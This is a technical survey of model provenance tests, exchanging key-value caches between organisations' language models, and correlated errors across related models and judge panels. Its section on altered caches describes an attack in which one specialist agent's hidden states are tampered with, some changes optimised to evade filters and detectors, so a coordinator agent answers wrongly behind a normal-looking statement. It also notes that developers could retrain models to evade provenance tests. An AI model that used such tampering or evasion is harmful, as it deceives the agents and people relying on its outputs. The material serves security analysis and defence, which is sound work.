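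Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 52 per cent of prompts and with the closest control model on 48 per cent. With 3,000 prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tries, so the test is positive. With 500 prompts, it would arise by chance about once in ten tries, too often for the investigator to draw a conclusion.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. One had 100 derivatives of ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 383 derivatives of 57 smaller ones. The test had to choose the parent from all the pretrained models. With 3,000 prompts, its precision (the share of positive verdicts that were right) was 90 to 95 per cent. Its recall (the share of derivatives it found) was 89 per cent for the first collection and 82 per cent for the second. If the investigator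 already suspects a particular parent, precision is close to 100 per cent.

Using more prompts raises recall but slightly lowers precision, because a larger sample also lets the test detect weak similarities between models with no common ancestor. Unrelated models can also be very similar. In the second collection, the two most similar pretrained models gave the same token on 64 per cent of random prompts. Choosing prompts on which the pretrained models disagree reduced this to 16 per cent and gave about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000.

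The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of control models. When the researchers drew only four at random, precision fell to 55 per cent in the first collection and below 10 per cent in the second, which included specialised models. Two independent medical models may agree often just because both were trained on medicine, and a control set without a medical model would make one appear to be derived from the other. The test also assumes that the developer hasn't altered the suspect model to avoid detection.

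### Looking for inherited mistakes

Chat services add another difficulty because they usually wrap each message in a template with extra text, such as a default system prompt, whereas a base model receives the prompt as it is. The same weights may therefore begin their replies with different tokens. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tries to avoid this by comparing which fixed options models choose instead of how they word their replies.

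Zhang and colleagues took the name of their method from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy came from which. They look for multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong. They start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and ask each one four times with the options in a different order. They keep a question if the source picks the same wrong answer more than half of the time and an unrelated Microsoft model rarely picks it. From these they select the 40 that best combine high confidence from the source with little agreement from the unrelated model. The suspect model then answers these 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of its 160 answers that match the source's.

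In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its source, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the Instruct version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21. Shared correct answers are poor evidence of ancestry because many good models give them.

The researchers tested the method on seven groups of eight related models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OLMo families. Each group has a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, which serve as sources, plus six other derivatives. Comparing each of the 14 sources with every other model gives 770 pairs, of which 98 are related. Three of the groups start from different Qwen models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B). Pairs that span these groups are hard negatives, meaning they are unrelated but easy to mistake for relatives because their architecture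 and training are so similar.

The table compares Stemma with four earlier methods. The AUC is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. "Found" is the share of related pairs that each method detects while wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

| Method | AUC, usual prompt formats | Found | AUC, plain prompts for all | Found |
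|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 88% | 0.965 | 90% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 19% | 0.988 | 82% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19% | 0.807 | 13% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10% | 0.652 | 4% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7% | 0.625 | 8% |

Stemma is far ahead of Model Provenance Testing when models receive their usual prompt formats. Much of that lead disappears when every model receives plain prompts, and the older test then has the higher AUC. Zhang and colleagues used only the raw share of matching tokens from the older test, without its comparison with control models, which might have helped when a chat template lowered a suspect's agreement with every source. An investigator who can download the suspect can choose the prompt format and has several good tests available. Stemma has a clear advantage when the suspect is a hosted chat service. It still found 94 per cent of related pairs when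 the researchers added system prompts, role-play instructions or retrieved documents, or changed how the models sampled their answers.

Of the 672 unrelated pairs, 96 are hard negatives, which combine a source from one Qwen group with a model from another. With false positives limited to 1 per cent, Stemma can have flagged at most six unrelated pairs in total, so it correctly separated at least 90 of these 96 while finding 86 of the 98 true relatives.

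Its questions come from a public test, so a developer who knew this could retrain a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues warn that a false accusation could cause legal harm and that nobody should rely on the score alone.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In early July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had just released the model's weights and said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. The group calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer of both models and compared how this figure changed from layer to layer. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, which the group considered far too high for independent models.

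Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had designed important parts of the architecture itself. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences.

The correlation is weak evidence of copying on its own. A parent's and child's weights normally line up number by number, but two models can match on this measure even if theirs don't, because reordering a matrix's neurons leaves its standard deviation unchanged. A correlation of 0.927 is also hard to interpret without control models, which would show how high unrelated models of similar size score. Huawei's denial doesn't rule out copying, because it depends on the company's own account of a training process that outsiders couldn't inspect.

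### Whether a positive verdict means that caches will work

No published study appears to have run provenance tests and cache exchanges on the same pairs of models to see whether the test results predict how well the exchange works. The known results suggest that a yes-or-no verdict on shared ancestry would be a poor predictor. A good provenance test should find shared ancestry in both the GLM and the Qwen3 updates described earlier, but the old version's cache worked well in the new version for GLM and badly for Qwen3.

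The degree of similarity might be more useful than a verdict on shared ancestry, since the same retraining that changes a model's answers also changes its internal states. But a symmetric measure can't predict whether an exchange will work better in one direction than the other. Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing whether the degree of similarity is useful. They passed caches directly between five pairs of sibling models and measured both the effects on the answers and the similarity of the models' keys and values. That comparison requires caches from both models, however, and anyone who has those can try the exchange itself.

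The most direct check is to try passing caches from one model to the other. The two models need caches of the same shape, the same tokenizer and compatible position encodings. The sender processes a set of test passages and passes its caches to the receiver. The receiver answers questions about each passage twice, once from its own cache and once from the sender's. The most informative result is the share of questions the receiver answers correctly from its own cache that it gets wrong from the sender's. The tester should also swap in the sender's cache of a different passage, as in the LatentMAS audits.

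The lookup task that Tao and colleagues used is a practical design for such a check. For each length, they wrote eight lists and asked 24 questions about each, covering entries near the beginning, middle and end. Their results also show how a check can mislead:

- Short passages can hide a loss. In the update from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017, the old cache cost the new version only 1 point of accuracy at 64,000 tokens, but 5 to 8 points at 128,000 to 512,000.
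- Ordinary prose can hide it too. The researchers compared the probabilities that DeepSeek's Flash-0731 gave to the next token with its own cache and with its predecessor's. On their scale, the difference for the lookup task rose from 2.9 at 512 tokens to 30.6 at 32,000. For continuing educational web text, it stayed between 3.0 and 3.6.
- A small sample leaves a lot of doubt. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 3-point loss in F1 ran from 0.1 to 6.6.
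- A sender's own score is a poor guide to its cache. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero on the lookup task because it began by reasoning and ran out of its eight-token limit. Its successor still answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly from its cache at 512 tokens.

A good result also applies only to the receiver tested. In KVShareArena, the cache-reuse benchmark described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that the loss differed even between two receivers with 8 billion parameters each. They published their evaluation software with fixed questions, reference scores for five receivers and an example of how to align positions, so a developer doesn't have to build the check from scratch.

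The check requires only the sender's caches for the test passages, so a company could test a partner's private derivative without seeing its weights. A failed exchange doesn't rule out a common ancestor. Customers of a hosted service that returns only text can't run the check and can use only the output tests.

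## What separate organisations would need before exchanging internal states

Two companies might each run a derivative of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which has read a 40,000-token contract that the other must answer questions about. Because the models share an ancestor, they have caches of the same shape, nearly the same internal coordinates and usually the same tokenizer. In experiments on related models, that was often enough for a useful exchange of internal states. But in those experiments one research group always ran both models, so it knew which weights it had loaded, how its software had numbered the tokens and in what format it had stored the cache. Two companies would have to give each other this information, and each would have to decide how far to trust what the other provided.

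| What the companies must settle | What common ancestry supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | A common starting checkpoint | The current revision and adapter, with some proof |
| Number format | Nothing | The precision and layout of the cache |
| Loss of quality | Rough compatibility | A measurement for this sender and this receiver |
| Positions and chat format | Usually the tokenizer and position encoding | The starting position, turn markers and instructions |
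| Transport | Nothing | A fast enough connection and an agreed message format |
| Loading | A cache of the right shape | Software that accepts an outside cache, and an operator who allows it |
| Integrity | Nothing | Evidence that nobody has altered the cache |

### Exact weights, measured loss and token positions

A model's name doesn't identify its weights, because the company may retrain the model without renaming it. A hash does identify them, because it is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. Liu wants researchers to report model hashes with every result on exchanged states. If both companies run published files, each can compare the other's hash with that of the public copy. If the sender's weights are private, the receiver has to trust the sender's hash, because it can't tell from a cache which file produced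 it. A provenance test wouldn't settle this, since last month's revision and this month's descend from the same ancestor.

The number format is easy to get wrong without noticing. Two common formats, float16 and bfloat16, both use 16 bits but divide them differently. If the sender writes the number 1 in float16 and the receiver's software reads it as bfloat16, it gets 0.0078 with no error message. Low precision seems less harmful. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) tested a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents that pass caches to one another. The agents solved 93.0 per cent of a set of school maths problems with the caches rounded to 8 bits, compared with 92.4 per cent without rounding.

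The companies also need to know how much quality they lose by exchanging caches. A DroidSpeak profile of the two models takes three hours and becomes unreliable when either company updates its model. If both companies update monthly and exchange caches in both directions, they need 48 profiles a year. They could run these without showing each other their weights, because the receiver needs only the sender's caches and hidden states for the sample texts.

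The sender's chat template often puts instructions before the contract, so the cache starts with those instructions and every later token shifts position. The markers around each turn may also be unfamiliar to the receiving model, even within one model family. For example, DeepSeek's distilled Llama models mark turns with different tokens from Meta's Instruct models. Cutting the instruction entries out of the cache would only partly help, because the sender's model had already attended to them when it computed the entries for the contract. The companies would do better to agree on one neutral opening for shared documents.

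Liu's survey adds that a sender should state whether the cache comes from prefill or decode and which positions it includes. If anything is missing or malformed, the receiver should reject the cache and ask for the text instead.

### The cost of sending a cache

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number:

$$32 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}$$

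The cache of the 40,000-token contract is therefore about 5.2 GB. The contract's text is 160 KB at roughly four characters per token, so the cache is about 33,000 times as large.

In return, the receiver skips the prefill. Liu's survey gives the condition under which this pays:

$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}}$$

$S$ is the size of the cache and $B$ the speed of the connection. The other terms are the time the receiver saves and the times for setting up the transfer, converting the cache and loading it. In DroidSpeak, Liu and colleagues measured two of these times for this case, 4 seconds for the prefill on an A100 and 0.08 seconds for loading a finished cache. Even if setting up and converting took no time, the transfer would have to finish within 3.92 seconds, which requires 1.34 GB per second, or about 10.7 gigabits per second.

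The next table shows how long the receiver would wait before it could start writing. The last column assumes compression to a fifth of the original size, about what Liu's survey reports for Q-KVComm, and ignores the time compression takes.

| Connection | Text, then prefill | Whole cache | Compressed cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.0 s | 42 s | 8.5 s |
| 10 gigabits per second | 4.0 s | 4.3 s | 0.9 s |
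| 100 gigabits per second | 4.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

Over a 1-gigabit connection, sending the cache takes ten times as long as sending the contract and letting the receiver read it. Inside a data centre, sending the cache is much faster. Liu and colleagues ran DroidSpeak on two machines in Microsoft's cloud linked by InfiniBand, a type of network for connecting machines in one building.

A graphics card three times as fast as an A100 would raise the break-even point to about 33 gigabits per second. A larger model lowers it, because prefill work grows faster than the cache. Llama-3-70B needs about nine times as much arithmetic per token as the 8B model, but its cache is only 2.5 times as large. Longer documents also lower the break-even point, since Liu and colleagues found that the wait for the first token grows more than in proportion to input length.

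DroidSpeak's partial recomputation would help a little here. If the receiver computes a block of 11 layers itself, as in the earlier example, the sender transmits 21 layers of cache and one layer of hidden states. These total about 3.8 GB and take about 3 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If the hidden states go first, the receiver can do its 1.4 seconds of computation while the rest arrives. It would then lose less quality and begin writing sooner than with the whole cache, and begin one second sooner than with plain text.

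The financial case is much worse. At 5 cents per gigabyte of outgoing data, a plausible cloud price, the transfer costs 26 cents. The 4 seconds of computing it replaces cost about 0.2 cents on an A100 at 2 dollars an hour. Asking many questions about the contract doesn't change this, because after one prefill the receiver has its own cache, which suits it better and can be reused for every question.

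Sending a cache makes more sense when the sender has already done work that a short message would lose. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied specialist agents that each read part of the evidence for a question and passed their full caches to a coordinator. The caches averaged 279 MB per question, and the estimated time to an answer was 2.4 seconds, compared with 3.0 when the specialists sent short written statements. All the agents ran on one machine, so neither time includes network transfer. Sending 279 MB over any connection slower than about 3.5 gigabits per second would cancel the 0.6-second advantage.

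### Protocols and serving software

In their 2025 versions, the two best-known protocols for connecting AI agents did not define a type for a model's internal state. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to give models access to tools and data, and Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for messages between agents. In those versions, MCP tools could return text, images, audio and files, and an A2A message consisted of text, files and structured data. Two companies could attach a cache as a file, but they would still have to agree privately on everything in the first table. MCP also writes binary data as text characters, which would increase the 5.2 GB to about 7 GB.

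Moving caches between machines is routine within one operator's cluster. Liu and colleagues name three systems that do it, vLLM Production Stack, NVIDIA's Dynamo and ByteDance's AIBrix, all of which share a cache only between requests to the same model. DroidSpeak also shares caches between related models. Its developers say that it "has been tested in enterprise settings", but its design assumes a single operator. It files each cache under a hash of the text, so a receiver must already have the text to find the cache. It also transfers caches with a PyTorch component intended for use between trusted machines.

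The reported uses of the research prototypes discussed here also stay within one operator's system. Of the 18 methods in Liu's survey, 12 assume that sender and receiver are the same model, including KVComm, although its tests included derivatives from different uploaders. One method hands caches from one mobile base station to the next as a user moves, but it was tested only in simulation and within one network. In KVMARK, one operator controls every agent.

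Most hosted services exchange only text with their customers and wouldn't let an outsider load a cache. Operators have good reasons for this. Liu warns that stale or hostile states can affect later turns of a conversation without leaving a readable trace, and a server with many customers would have to keep each imported cache strictly separate.

If separate organisations start to share caches, a hosting platform seems the most likely place for it to happen. A service that runs derivatives of one checkpoint for many customers already has the exact weights, controls the software and has a fast internal network. It could let one customer's model reuse another's cache of a public document without either customer handling the data. This would still be one operator's system, and it would save the platform money without giving the two customers a common format.

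### When somebody alters a cache

A person reading a tampered message may notice something odd, but a tampered cache looks like any other block of numbers. Brito and Baquero tested how much damage tampered caches could do. Each specialist agent sent the coordinator a short written statement along with its cache. All agents ran Qwen3-4B, and 65 questions required combining evidence from several specialists.

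The coordinator gave exactly the right answer to 33.8 per cent of the questions when it received unaltered caches, compared with 23.1 per cent when it received only the statements. This difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA the caches gave a 21-point advantage.

The researchers then tampered with one specialist per question. In the runs with altered caches, the written statement stayed as it was.

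| What happened to one specialist | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% |
| It argued for a wrong answer | 23.1% |
| Crude changes to its cache | 0% |
| Changes optimised against the coordinator | 7.7% |

The first row differs slightly from 33.8 because it comes from a separate run. Reversing the direction of the same entries left the score about the same, so the damage depends on the kind of change.

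A simple filter that compared each specialist's key sizes with those of its peers caught the crude changes on all 65 questions and never rejected an honest specialist. It caught none of the optimised ones, because the attacker had kept the keys at a normal size. A trained detector did no better once the attacker accounted for it. The optimised attack requires the coordinator's weights and a change tailored to each question. Most of the damage disappeared when the researchers reused a change on other questions.

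The proposed remedy is a message authentication code. Before sending, the specialist's software lists its identity, the session, the model, a hash of the written statement, the shape and format of the cache, and a hash of the cache itself. It then calculates a code from this list and a secret key that the receiver also holds. Anyone who alters the cache in transit can't produce a matching code without the key. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The researchers had not saved every cache in full, so this trial relied partly on stored descriptions, but the technique is standard and there is little reason to doubt the result. When the coordinator dropped a cache that failed the check and worked with the rest, it scored 33.8 per cent, as well as it did with untouched caches.

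The code protects a cache only after the sender has signed it. If an intruder controls the sender's system, or the sender itself produces a misleading cache, the code is still valid. That is a large gap between two companies, because each has to worry about the other's systems and motives as well as the connection. Because the two sides share a key, either can produce a valid code, so neither could prove to an auditor which of them made a disputed cache. This matters little within one company. Digital signatures, which only one party can produce, would solve the problem. Hashing also takes time. A processor core that hashes 2 GB per second needs 2.6 seconds for the contract's cache, although the software can spread the work over several cores.

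Beheshti and Xu's KVMARK protects a cache by adding a faint watermark to it. The watermark makes tiny changes to 16 of the 128 numbers in each head's keys and values, and a secret key determines where they go. Someone with the secret key can measure the watermark's strength, and a cache passes if it scores above 0.01. In 1,500 transfers between agents, the lowest score with the right secret key was 0.291, and the highest with a wrong one was 0.007. The watermark didn't measurably reduce accuracy. The secret key can also depend on the question, and then only 1 in 500 caches copied from another question passed.

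The watermark is good evidence of who made a cache but much weaker evidence that nobody has changed it. After random changes to the values in the caches, the agents solved none of 500 maths problems, yet the average watermark score only fell from 0.307 to 0.291. Beheshti and Xu report a 100 per cent detection rate for such attacks, but this means that their software still found the watermark, so these caches would have passed under their rule. Comparing the scores layer by layer did expose the tampering, in all 17 altered layers and none of the other 19. But that test compared 500 altered caches with clean copies of the same caches, and a receiver in another company would have one cache and no clean copy. Beheshti and Xu suggest using typical scores as a baseline but have not tested this.

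Several other features tie KVMARK to a single operator. One party holds a master secret that generates every agent's key, so it could forge anyone's watermark. Dropping tokens from a cache disrupts the pattern and causes false alarms, so organisations could not shrink a transfer that way. Adding and checking the watermark took 0.38 seconds for a 14-token cache, and Beheshti and Xu say the time grows in proportion to length. The contract would take about 18 minutes, although most of that time comes from slow Python code that they expect to speed up a great deal.

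### What people can read in a cache

A written message between two companies' agents is also a record that an employee can check, a lawyer can produce in a dispute, and an engineer can use to find out what went wrong. Liu calls this the decisive advantage of natural language. People cannot use a 5.2 GB cache directly in any of these ways.

Anyone with the weights can recover much of the text a cache was computed from. In Llama's first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token itself, because no other token has influenced its hidden state yet and Llama encodes positions only in queries and keys. The receiver can calculate this vector for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, then match each value vector in the cache to its token. If the sender has fine-tuned its model, the vectors will be slightly off, but the closest match should usually be right. Sharing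 a document's cache therefore doesn't keep its wording secret, and the sender's private instructions are just as exposed. Leaving out the early layers would make recovery harder. LCGuard, a method that Beheshti and Xu describe, transforms caches before transfer to make private input harder to reconstruct.

The recovered text isn't a reliable guide to what the cache will do, though, because somebody could alter the later layers and leave the first one unchanged. Some entries also don't correspond to any text. Brito and Baquero's specialists took five reasoning steps without producing words, and the attacks on their caches changed only the entries from those steps.

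Supporters of exchanging internal states answer that people don't need to read everything. Agents would pass caches for intermediate work and use text for final answers and anything that needs human approval. Where the parties don't fully trust each other, Liu recommends sending a short readable statement with each cache, and a code that binds the two together.

Brito and Baquero's specialists worked similarly, and reading their statements did little to protect the coordinator. In the runs where one specialist argued for a wrong answer, a verifier that read only the statements rejected 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones. It did no better with altered caches, which came with normal-looking statements. A code can prove that a statement and a cache left the sender together, but not that they agree. Models trained to describe a related model's hidden states might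 help check this, but their results so far are uneven, and nobody has tried them on caches from another company.

Liu recommends natural language for exchanges across organisations. He recommends internal states for closely coupled agents with compatible models, when speed matters and the user doesn't need to see the message.

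## Errors and weaknesses that descendants have in common

Models from two companies may make the same mistakes if they descend from the same weights, even if the companies never exchange anything. An error that a base model picked up in pretraining may survive in both products, so a customer who checks one against the other could get the same wrong answer from both. How much this matters depends on how many errors related models share, and on whether unrelated models would have made the same ones anyway.

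### Three models that each err one time in ten

Suppose three models each answer 10 per cent of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three fail together on 0.1 per cent of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the models are identical, they fail together on 10 per cent. The table shows how many questions out of 10,000 all three would get wrong. The middle row assumes that the models behave identically on 40 per cent of the questions and independently on the rest, which gives any two of them an error correlation of 0.4.

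| Errors | No model wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7,290 | 2,430 | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 7,974 | 1,458 | 162 | 406 | 568 |
| Identical | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every row contains 3,000 wrong answers, because correlation doesn't change the number of errors. It makes the models get more of the same questions wrong, and neither a second opinion nor a majority vote can catch those shared errors.

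*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, with hiring as its main example. It shows that firms can do worse as a group when they all use the same ranking of applicants, even if that ranking is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. After the first firm hires the top applicant, the second takes the next name from the same list, with the same mistakes in it, whereas a separate judgement would have added information. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the question to systems that share only some components. Fine-tuned relatives fit that description because they share a pretrained model.

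When firms screen job applicants with language models that make similar errors, the same people can be rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all firms use the same model for the same job, the figure must be 75 per cent, because they all interview the same quarter. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

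The results changed when each simulated firm had one post and kept making offers until it was filled. When all firms used the same model, applicants who received offers tended to receive several, so they ended up at firms they liked better. Firms did worst with one common model and best when each used the newest model from some company, although those models were more correlated than a random selection. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, for its own model of a hiring market, that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A customer who wants a second opinion gets no such offsetting benefit, because a second opinion is valuable only for its independence.

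### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured correlated errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. Their Hugging Face data covered 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Their data from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, covered 71 models, many of them closed, and 14,042 four-option questions. They then estimated how the agreement varies with the features of a pair.

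| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement between two models | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On the first leaderboard, a common architecture has a clear effect of 7.6 points, which is modest next to the 30 points that separate the average pair from chance. Architecture is also a crude proxy for ancestry. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, count as having the same architecture but come from separate pretraining runs. The 7.6 points therefore average over pairs that descend from a common checkpoint and pairs that don't, and the effect of a common checkpoint could be much larger.

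On Helm, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, which Meta built on its 70-billion-parameter language model, chose the same wrong answer as Llama-3.1-70B 97 per cent of the time. The highest agreement Kim and colleagues mention, 99.87 per cent, was between Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer. They know of no public statement that links the two. Agreement that high would be a reason to run a proper provenance test.

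Random guessing is too low a baseline for the other pairs, though. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and one option is Sydney, nearly every model that gets it wrong will choose Sydney, whoever trained it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating, for each question, how often the remaining models give the same wrong answer. It concludes that provider and architecture poorly predict whether two models will fail independently. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may prefer them.

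### Common ancestors or common training data

If accuracy itself makes models err alike, then developers who avoid each other's base models gain less independence than they might expect. The strongest evidence for this comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

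$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 81 per cent of the time and would pick the same wrong option 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 of the time, so the expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is 0.813. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, $\kappa_p$ is 0.067 / 0.187, or about 0.36. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracy explains. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

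Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Lineages within a single company can't explain this trend because the comparison excluded them, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Smaller tests suggest that training data contributes to the similarity. Falcon3-7B, from a developer in Abu Dhabi, and Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity score of 0.042 as base models and 0.173 as instruction-tuned models, although nobody had merged or exchanged weights in between. Developers probably train on similar collections of instructions, often with the same style of answer. Falcon3-Mamba is a different type of network without attention layers, but its base model was more similar to the Falcon3 transformer (0.062) than that transformer was to Llama (0.042).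 Each comparison involves a single pair of models and the scores are small, but in both cases similar training seems to matter more than similar design.

Outsiders often can't check which models were trained on the same text. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

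Closed models from rival companies also make similar errors, although one high correlation overstates the similarity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0 and is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned nothing in common. Part of the reported correlation comes from the events being hard to predict.

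*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by using rough estimates of quantities, whose errors can take any size. On its four sets of questions, the average errors of different models correlated at between 0.41 and 0.83. Models tend to misjudge very large and very small quantities in similar ways, and after removing that tendency the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.69. The errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than those of other models. If the models' biases were independent, averaging the estimates of 15 models should shrink the bias by a factor of 3.87, but on one set it didn't shrink at all. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items hardly changed the result.

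These findings seem to conflict with Stemma, a provenance test that identifies about nine in ten related models by their shared mistakes, but two differences probably explain this. Most of these studies define a family by brand, so their families include many models that share no weights. Stemma also excludes mistakes that an unrelated model tends to make. Most of the mistakes that two related models share are therefore probably ones that nearly every model makes, and inheritance adds a smaller set of unusual ones. Choosing a model from an independent lineage protects a customer only against the unusual ones.

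### Panels of judges

Companies often use language models to grade the output of other models, and they use several judges in the hope that the errors cancel out. A standard formula converts a panel of $n$ judges, whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the number of effective votes approaches $1/\bar\rho$ as the number of judges grows. Even a thousand would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

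Studies disagree about whether the judges should come from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. That held across most of 73 other panels with varied families, prompts and training seeds, although one dataset showed an effect of family. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, found that errors among 21 judge configurations correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Some of its configurations differ in their prompts, so part of the 0.53 may come from the same model judging twice.

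Even if the 0.53 is right, mixing families adds only about one vote. By the formula, twenty-one judges with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes, and with a correlation of 0.34 they are equivalent to 2.7. That gain may well be worthwhile, since the whole panel was equivalent to only 2.6 votes and still beat each individual judge in it.

A model used as a judge can also favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mark free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. It passed 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent correct against 41). All nine judges showed this bias, even towards unrelated models that made similar mistakes, and it remained after the researchers controlled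 for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

Similarity also limits what one model can teach another. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, the larger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. Similarity varied mainly between tasks and hardly at all between pairs of models, so this doesn't show that related models make poor teachers. It does suggest that a teacher can pass on an unwanted trait through subliminal learning even when it has no useful knowledge to teach.

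### Committees that run on one model

A committee of agents with identical weights is the extreme case of common ancestry. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave 100 school maths problems to three copies of Qwen2.5-14B with different roles (a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert). Each copy wrote a short draft, and a separate small model turned the drafts into vectors. The average cosine similarity between two drafts' vectors was 0.888. The effective rank of the three vectors was 2.17, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 3 (fully independent).

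The two numbers are one finding, because any three vectors with a cosine of 0.888 between each pair must have an effective rank of about 2.2. The cosine is also hard to interpret, because drafts about the same problem will be similar whoever wrote them, and Patel did not test a committee of different models for comparison.

Patel's remedy gives more weight to unusual drafts. Each agent sees the opening of the others' drafts and answers again, and its vote then counts in proportion to 1 minus its average cosine with the other two. With three agents this changes very little. If $s_{12}$ is the cosine between agents 1 and 2, the weights satisfy

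$$w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 1 - s_{12}$$

which is never negative. Two agents that give the same answer therefore outvote the third, exactly as they would in an ordinary vote, and the weights matter only if all three answers differ. The results fit this. The remedy scored 87 per cent in the first run, compared with 84 for a plain vote among five answers from one agent. In the second run both scored 85, and with another model producing the vectors, on 50 of the problems, the remedy scored 80 against 86. Patel acknowledges that the differences lie within the noise. The practical advice is sounder: before paying for ten agents, measure how much three of them differ, and don't treat their agreement as confirmation.

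Mixing models is the more obvious remedy, but the results depend on the agents' task. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), adding agents running the same model soon stopped helping, and two fully diverse agents did better than sixteen identical ones. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that mixed-model groups produced more varied ideas than single-model groups, though some of its comparisons cover only five topics.

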